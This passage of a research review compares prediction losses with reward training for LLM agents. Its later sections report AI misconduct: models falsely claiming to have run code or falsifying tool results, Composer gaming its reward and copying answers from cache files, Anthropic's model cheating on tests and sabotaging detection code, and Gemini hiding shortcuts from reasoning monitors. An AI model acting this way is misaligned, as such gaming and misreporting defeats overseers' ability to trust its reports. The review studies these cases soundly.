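| Mismatched observations | 14.5% | 70.8% | 49.6% |
| Coin-flip reward | 14.3% | 74.1% | 55.7% |

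The untrained model failed because nearly everything it wrote was invalid. None of the rewards scored an action, so training improved the actions only indirectly. True observations helped least, and Che and colleagues did not establish why.

The order was the same on ScienceWorld with 64 attempts. Models solved 11.5% of the 200 tasks (23) after training with true observations, 14.5% (29) with mismatched ones and 16.0% (32) with the coin flip, against 9.5% (19) without training. These counts are small, and no model solved more than 2% of tasks in a single attempt, so the results add little evidence because the environment was too hard for these models.

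### Does the score have to depend on the prediction?

Che and colleagues also randomly shuffled the scores within each group of eight predictions. With true observations, this lowered pass@1 on ALFWorld from 37.3% to 28.4% and pass@64 from 83.9% to 71.5%. With mismatched observations, pass@1 fell from 34.6% to 31.7% and pass@64 from 83.2% to 75.5%, even though prediction accuracy rose by 22 points. A score that depends on what the model wrote therefore seems to help even when the target is wrong.

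In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) found a related effect using paired copies of a model. Both copies in a pair received the same rewards, but the rewards depended on only one copy's answers. That copy learned a later task faster in every pair.

The results with shuffled scores also point to a weakness in the audit. Neither a shuffled score nor a coin flip indicates which of the eight predictions was better, so the two should have similar effects. Yet pass@64 was 72% to 76% with shuffled scores and 87% with the coin flip. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training, because a group with eight equal scores produces no policy-gradient update, and coin flips produce such a group less than 1% of the time. The rest may be chance. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling tasks, not from repeating the training, so they don't show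 how much two runs of the same condition would differ.

This uncertainty affects the finer comparisons, such as the poor results from true observations when the agent wrote its own actions, but it hardly affects the main result. When the actions were listed, all seven trained models, including those with shuffled scores, had a pass@1 between 26.7% and 37.3%, compared with 11.5% for the untrained model.

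### Fewer loops

The clearest change shared by the trained models was that they spent far less time in loops. The untrained model spent a quarter of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions, while the models trained with GRPO spent 2% to 5%. Avoiding loops can greatly improve the performance of an agent limited to 30 steps, even if it has learned nothing more about kitchens.

The trained models also compared alternative actions more often, though the evidence for this is weaker. A language model labelled 300 steps per condition. By its labels, the untrained model compared two or more possible actions in 7.7% of steps, and the rate was 12.3% after training on true observations, 9.7% with mismatched ones and 12.7% with the coin flip. The difference between 7.7% and 9.7% is only six steps. The same language model also labelled steps where the agent dropped one action for another,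 and reviewers confirmed only 40 of 60 of those labels.

In one attempt, an agent trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple. It wrote that the microwave wouldn't work, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave "just in case". The microwave heated the apple, and the agent finished the task in 14 steps. Its prediction was wrong, but trying the microwave anyway had little downside and revealed the mistake.

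More generally, the models trained on true and mismatched observations made very different predictions but chose similar actions after reasoning. At 710 fixed points in the game, Che and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability each model gave the true next observation to the probability it gave a wrong one. This ratio was typically about 10,000 times higher for the model trained on true observations.

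The researchers then applied the coin flip to VisualWebArena, where an agent uses websites through screenshots. Rewarding true predictions there would require another model to describe each screenshot in words, which the coin flip doesn't need. The coin flip raised pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8%, or from 70 to 80 of 201 tasks, and pass@1 from 11.5% to 12.7%. The share of steps spent in loops fell from 57% to 46%. The gain in pass@64 is barely significant (p = 0.04), and the experiment had no condition with true observations, so it can't show that the coin flip works as well as rewarding true predictions.

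### Random rewards in mathematics

The coin-flip condition follows a surprising result from mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several rewards, some of them useless by design. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, started at 49.4% and rose by these amounts:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
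| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

It isn't enough to reply that most of the rewarded answers happened to be right. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so if most of the rewarded answers are right, most of the penalised ones are right too. Because the advantage $A$ is independent of the answer $y$, the average policy gradient is

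$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = 0.$$

Single updates still move the model, but in random directions.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which the formula leaves out. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops gaining once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed it, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

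Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a useful habit that clipping could strengthen. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. Coin-flip training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 96%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

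The effect of useless rewards depends on the model family. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from them or got worse. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, so strengthening that habit would not help.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes it to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The paper also notes that a mismatched prompt format probably made the starting score too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers of this kind. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that higher score, the coin flip would have added only about 6.5 points.

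Leaked questions and clipping don't explain all of the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach a model much, and they also report gains from random rewards in a Llama model. They argue that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so a random reward seldom reinforces one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found gains for Llama, but only on certain tasks, and Llama almost never wrote code.

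*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that the model itself matters. It compares two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Both were then trained on the same answers with the same coin flips, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. The problems were newly generated, so leaked test questions can't be the whole explanation.

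Gains varied widely between runs. The best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, in a group whose average gain was 4.5 points. Identifying the best run requires the correct answers, so the average better measures what coin-flip rewards achieve. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the cause of these gains an open question.

These studies suggest two checks on the audit. Che and colleagues made a single update from each batch of predictions, so the probability ratios were always 1 and clipping can't explain their coin-flip result. But their GRPO runs included a small entropy term, which normally favours varied output. Its effect doesn't average to zero, so it could have reduced looping even without the coin-flip rewards. A run with a constant reward would test this, because it would keep the entropy term and remove the coin flips. Repeating the coin-flip runs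 with new seeds and another model family would show how much of the gain was due to luck or specific to Qwen.

### What the audit leaves open

The audit tested models with 7 billion parameters that performed very poorly at the start. A model that loops or writes invalid actions can improve in many ways without learning what its actions lead to. A competent agent has fewer such faults, so accurate prediction might account for more of its gains.

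The audit also stopped before any training on task success. In the original RWML experiments, agents that trained on prediction before the task reward ended up performing better than agents that trained on the task reward alone. Nobody has shown whether training on mismatched observations would provide the same benefit. The Rubik's cube experiments offer some evidence that what a model learns before reward training matters, since models that tracked the cube better gained more from later reward training, but those experiments had no placebo either.

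ECHO adds cross-entropy on the terminal's output to a task reward. Shrivastava and colleagues measured its benefit against GRPO alone. Both agents were trained on the task reward, so general benefits of reward training, such as fewer invalid commands, can't explain the difference between them. The added loss could still help for reasons unrelated to learning what commands do. For example, it may partly restore general language skills, as Prime Intellect's Wikipedia results suggest.

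### A placebo for ECHO

A direct test would train three agents: one with GRPO alone, one with GRPO and a loss for predicting the true terminal output, and one with GRPO and the same loss on output from other commands. The third agent must still read the real output before choosing its next command, so the trainer can't swap the text in the rollout. It would instead copy the transcript up to each command, add the wrong output to the copy, and calculate the prediction loss there. The trainer should also calculate the second agent's loss on copies, with the true output added.

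The choice of wrong output determines what the test isolates. For example, the trainer could follow a `git commit` with the output of a `git commit` from another repository. The agent would still learn what such messages look like, but not how they depend on the current files. If the trainer used a directory listing instead, the agent would not even learn what kind of output the command produces.

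The two losses also need to be scaled so that they produce updates of similar size. Wrong output is harder to predict and produces larger updates, so a weight of 0.05 could do as much damage as a weight of 0.2 did in ECHO's own runs. The placebo agent would then do worse because of the larger updates rather than because it was trained to predict wrong output. Several seeds per condition would distinguish the effect from chance, and a test on unseen terminal output would confirm that only the agent trained on correct output had learned to predict it.

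In the closest published test, Lu and colleagues added their PaW loss to GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and replaced the true observations with mismatched ones or random tokens. True observations improved the agent's performance over plain GRPO, but both replacements left it close to plain GRPO. This is evidence that correct content matters when a task reward is present, and it points in the opposite direction from the audit's result.

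The test is less decisive than it looks, because PaW's loss gives almost no weight to tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Nearly all random tokens fall into this group, so the random-token placebo was bound to behave like plain GRPO. Mismatched observations are a fairer control because they share many ordinary phrases with true ones, but they probably still changed the weights less than a cross-entropy placebo would. No published study seems to have run the test with ECHO's loss.

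Zhang and colleagues ran a shuffled-observation control, but for SFT, where no task reward accompanies the prediction loss. Their main experiment varied the timing of prediction instead of its content. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on demonstrations in three ways, continued with the same GRPO training, and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| What SFT trained on | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
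|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Commands and output together | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Output first, then commands | 5.3% | 16.9% | 11.9% | 23.6% |

The models in the last two rows learned to predict the same true output for the same number of tokens, but only joint training helped, and it helped the larger model only over many attempts. Learning to predict correct output was therefore not enough on its own. The standard errors at pass@16 are 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the 8B result is fairly clear and the 4B result is not. Joint training also left the agent's commands more varied, but this variety alone does not seem to explain the gains over many attempts. When Zhang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the commands-only agent until its output was equally varied, no score changed by more than 0.7 points.

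## What is known from deployed agents

Most of the agents in the controlled experiments are small models that were trained for a few hundred steps. Companies train deployed agents at a much larger scale, and several have published recipes that show where in training they use each loss. Reports on how those agents behave are weaker evidence about the effects of each loss, because outsiders rarely know which part of the training produced a behaviour.

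### How much computation goes to reward

For some recent models, reward training took more computation than pre-training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a December lecture, compares the two in GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran:

| Model | Date | Pre-training | Reward training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 0.05 |
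| Beam, from Reflection | October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines | November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 |

The last ratio is an estimate, because Thinking Machines published how long pre-training took but not how many processors it used. GPU-hours also overstate how much arithmetic reward training involves, because the processors spend much of their time generating rollouts.

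Some of the computation used in reward-driven training goes to things other than learning. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists language models that grade the attempts and systems that monitor the agent's reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Long tasks also add to the total computation. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

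Reward-driven training can use a larger share of the computation without supplying a larger share of the information. Beam's training included more than 100 million rollouts. If each earned a single right-or-wrong score, the rewards conveyed at most one bit each, or about 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different model from about the same time, was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. At Thinking Machines' rough figure of 1 bit per token, that is about 330,000 times as much information. Graded rewards would raise Beam's figure, but not enough to close the gap.

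### Where each loss enters

According to Lambert, the main change in 2026 was that developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one. They merge them through on-policy distillation, using the specialists as teachers for a single student. Lambert credits Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) with introducing on-policy distillation with several teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe similar recipes. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes a more traditional recipe in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

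| Model | Prediction loss | Reward | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Pre-training, then SFT | Trains the specialists; can also be added during distillation | Last stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Pre-training, then fine-tuning of each specialist | GRPO for each specialist | Last stage, with more than ten teachers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Pre-training, then SFT in two stages | GRPO on all tasks together, then specialist training | Two rounds, with more than ten teachers |
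| Composer 2 | More pre-training of an existing model, Kimi K2.5, then a short SFT | Last stage | None described |

NVIDIA uses the specialists because when one model trains on every kind of task, each kind supplies only a few examples per batch, which dilutes its signal. DeepSeek dropped its mixed reward stage. *DeepSeek-V4* also departs from the usual distillation formula, which scores only the token the student sampled. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, because the single-token estimate was noisy and often made training unstable.

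Xiaomi published scores from before and after the merger:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 (reward-trained) | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 (reward-trained) | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench, customer service | 75.9 | 79.6 (reward-trained) | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp, difficult web searches | 42.5 | 51.7 (SFT) | 45.4 |
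| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student acquired most of the reward-trained teachers' abilities. But the last two rows don't fit the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains". On BrowseComp the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points, and the best teacher there had been trained by SFT, not by reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a similar problem with a later NVIDIA model, where some scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined.

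Developers differ on whether to keep a task reward when merging specialist models. Xiaomi adds a reward-based advantage to the teacher's signal by default. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of twelve specialists in which the only objective is to match the teachers.

Cursor's researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, followed by the same SFT and the same reward training. Checkpoints with lower prediction loss earned higher reward afterwards, as Shen and colleagues had found in chess, though Cursor compared only three. Cursor also reports that average performance and best-of-K, which counts the best of several attempts, both rose during Composer 2's reward training. The rise in best-of-K is evidence against the view that reward only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. It is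 also consistent with the experiments in which broad training preserved coverage, but Cursor did not isolate the cause.

Fine-tuning on transcripts copies bad habits along with good ones. When choosing transcripts for software repair, NVIDIA discarded attempts that edited code without running tests, looped between editing and testing, or used certain git commands. The git transcript at the start of this reference uses one of those commands, `cherry-pick`, so this filter would have excluded it.

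### Whether developers train on tool output

In the four recipes above, the descriptions of the training objectives don't specify whether the terminal's replies count in the loss. Cursor comes closest, saying that the final reward applies to "all tokens produced by the model". This implies that the reward loss masks observations, but it would be compatible with a separate prediction loss on them. (Tool output does affect Composer 2's reward in another way. The penalty for long rollouts counts it, so training favours commands that print less.)

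Xiaomi and NVIDIA define their distillation formulas over tokens that the student sampled, which excludes terminal output. DeepSeek's method compares the student with the teacher across the whole vocabulary, so it could in principle cover terminal output too. The student would then learn the teacher's predictions of what a command prints.

Other papers make the mask explicit. *ACC* (2026) calls masking all tool responses standard in SFT for agents, and *WEFT* (2026), a recipe for general tool use, leaves them out of its loss. *WEFT* also gives no positive advantage to tokens in a turn that contains a malformed tool call or repeats itself without progress, though they can still receive a negative one. Under this rule, a malformed command in the one successful attempt at the git task would get an advantage of 0 instead of +2.65.

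Many deployed models may learn to predict tool output during mid-training, without anyone calling it world modelling. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that mid-training included agent data. *TrajLong* (2026) describes two ways to use agent transcripts at that stage. One computes the loss on every token, including tool output, and the other masks tool output and prompts. DeepSeek does not say which it chose. If it used the ordinary pre-training loss, which covers every token, the model learned to predict terminal output before any training on reward.

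Developers can now turn on the prediction loss during reward training for only some tasks. Prime Intellect recommends it for terminal tasks but not for web search.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's tests and risks, but no comparable training recipes for their current flagship models. They don't disclose the loss masks, the weights on the different losses, the full set of rewards, or how much data each stage used. Lambert says in his slides, without giving a source, that the latest GPT models use multi-teacher distillation. The slides also include an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computation falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for reward-driven and other post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and neither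 company supplied the breakdown.

### Invented tool results

Verma warned that a model trained to predict tool output would write the output itself instead of calling the tool. Deployed models do sometimes report results that no tool returned.

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, April 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no way to do so in these tests. In one conversation, it said it had done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers over. When users questioned such claims, the model often defended them with more invented details. OpenAI's other reasoning models falsely claimed to have run code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had less reward training on reasoning.

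That difference suggests that reward may be a cause, and Transluce lists it as one possibility. A reward for correct final answers doesn't penalise a false account of how the model reached them. Transluce also suggests two other possible causes. One is ordinary hallucination from pre-training. The other is that the product removed the model's reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model had no record to consult and had to produce something plausible. The models differed in too many ways for the comparison to separate these causes.

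Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already making up the output of its Python code before Shao and colleagues gave it any reward, so reward training isn't necessary for the behaviour. Documents in which code is followed by its result are common, and a model that continues such a document will write both. In this case the model learned the habit through prediction, and reward training made it more frequent, even when rewards were assigned at random.

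OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that earlier models had made up information when a tool such as the web browser was unreliable. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on tasks in which the tools were disabled or returned errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. On conversations resembling real use, a monitor flagged 2.1% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3. The deceptive category covers more than made-up tool results, and the two models differ in many ways besides this training. Still, the result suggests that a reward can reduce fabrication when the grader checks for it.

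Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model occasionally falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected.

None of these cases tests Verma's explanation, because no developer has said whether it trained its models on tool output. Even a model whose training masked every observation could have learned from web pages what a test log looks like. Researchers could test the explanation by giving OpenAI's disabled tools to two copies of an agent that differ only in whether training masked the observations.

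Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a remedy for a related mistake, calling a tool that doesn't exist. Such a call might be one of hundreds in a rollout, so it hardly affects the final reward. The trainer inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and records how the model's probabilities change. For that turn only, a distillation loss then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder towards those with it. This applies the self-distillation of Hübotter and colleagues to a single step, alongside the ordinary reward.

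### Rewards that taught the wrong thing

Developers can trace a behaviour to a reward more reliably than outsiders can, because they can look up what the reward was and change it. Cursor, which updates its Composer model from user reactions as often as every five hours, has published two clear examples. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in one case, Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

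A policy gradient can produce this without rewarding a broken call. If the usual attempts at a hard task score below the baseline, training lowers their probability. Broken calls are discarded and get no update, so they gain some of the probability that the usual attempts lose. The researchers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other example, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. The model learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until the researchers changed the reward. This case is convincing because the behaviour followed a specific gap in the scoring. But Jackson and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they describe the model as having "figured out" the trick, because the training update works the same way whether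 or not the model represents the scoring rule.

Composer 2.5 passed the tests in some of its training tasks by partly copying the answer. In these tasks, Cursor had deleted a feature from a working program and asked the model to write it again. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface.

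In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how such cheating affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a pre-trained model knowledge of several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or by training it further on invented documents that described them. One way was to exit the program with a code that signals success before any test could fail. They then trained the model by reward in environments they had chosen from Anthropic's production training because such tricks worked there.

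The model learned to cheat, and other kinds of misconduct appeared at about the same point in training. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious goals. It also cooperated with fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misconduct persisted in agent tasks.

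The reward alone did not determine this outcome. In another version, Anthropic told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic's explanation is that pre-training text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat becomes more prone to that conduct too, unless the context makes the cheating legitimate. If so, what the model learned by predicting text determined how the rewarded behaviour generalised.

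Because the researchers controlled the training, this is much stronger evidence about cause than any observation of a released model. It doesn't show that Anthropic's released models went through the same process, because the researchers deliberately chose exploitable environments and supplied the tricks in advance.

### A penalty on the wrong tokens

In October 2026, Google described an accident with a similar lesson in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for shortcuts was meant to apply to the model's actions, but in one training run it also applied to its written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

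Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for passing a test and a penalty of 0.5 for discussing a shortcut in its reasoning. An attempt that passes by taking the shortcut and discusses it scores 0.5, while one that takes it silently scores 1. GRPO compares the two within a group and makes the silent one more likely. Reasoning tokens are action tokens, so they receive the advantage just as commands do, and penalizing the disclosure trains the agent to stop disclosing shortcuts.

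Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The three companies have published few other specific facts about their rewards. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behaviour.

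### How often leading models guess

Right-or-wrong scores encourage guessing, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do it with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The first figure below comes from its November 2026 report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published in October:

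| Model | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it differs from the share of all questions a model answers wrongly. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest is wrong 24% of the time. One that answers only 30% correctly and guesses wrong on 30% of the rest is wrong 21% of the time, though its hallucination rate is about half as high. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so the rate excludes them.

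All three developers use both prediction and reward, so the spread from 4% to 59% shows that combining them does not make guessing unavoidable. What Google did differently cannot be determined from these rates. A penalty for wrong answers or a calibration score like that of Damani and colleagues would lower the rate. Fine-tuning on examples of declining to answer could lower it using only the prediction loss. The models also ran at different effort settings.

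### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, concluded from behaviour of this kind that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

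The incidents at Cursor, Anthropic and Google support the premise that models learn to exploit their graders. They provide less evidence about a takeover, which would also require capable models to pursue such aims outside training and defeat the people trying to stop them. Anthropic's experiment provides the closest evidence because cheating on tests led to sabotage elsewhere, but the researchers had arranged the conditions.

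Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about the same problem, though they are not responding to Christiano. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, who notice if their work isn't done. Each attempt to cheat then serves as a bug report, and if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The argument works for broken tool calls, which leave a visible trace within hours. It is weaker for flaws that users can't see, such as a false account of how the model reached a correct answer. Cursor also expects its agents to take on longer tasks, with users checking in every few hours or less often, so each fault would have more time to do damage before anyone reported it.
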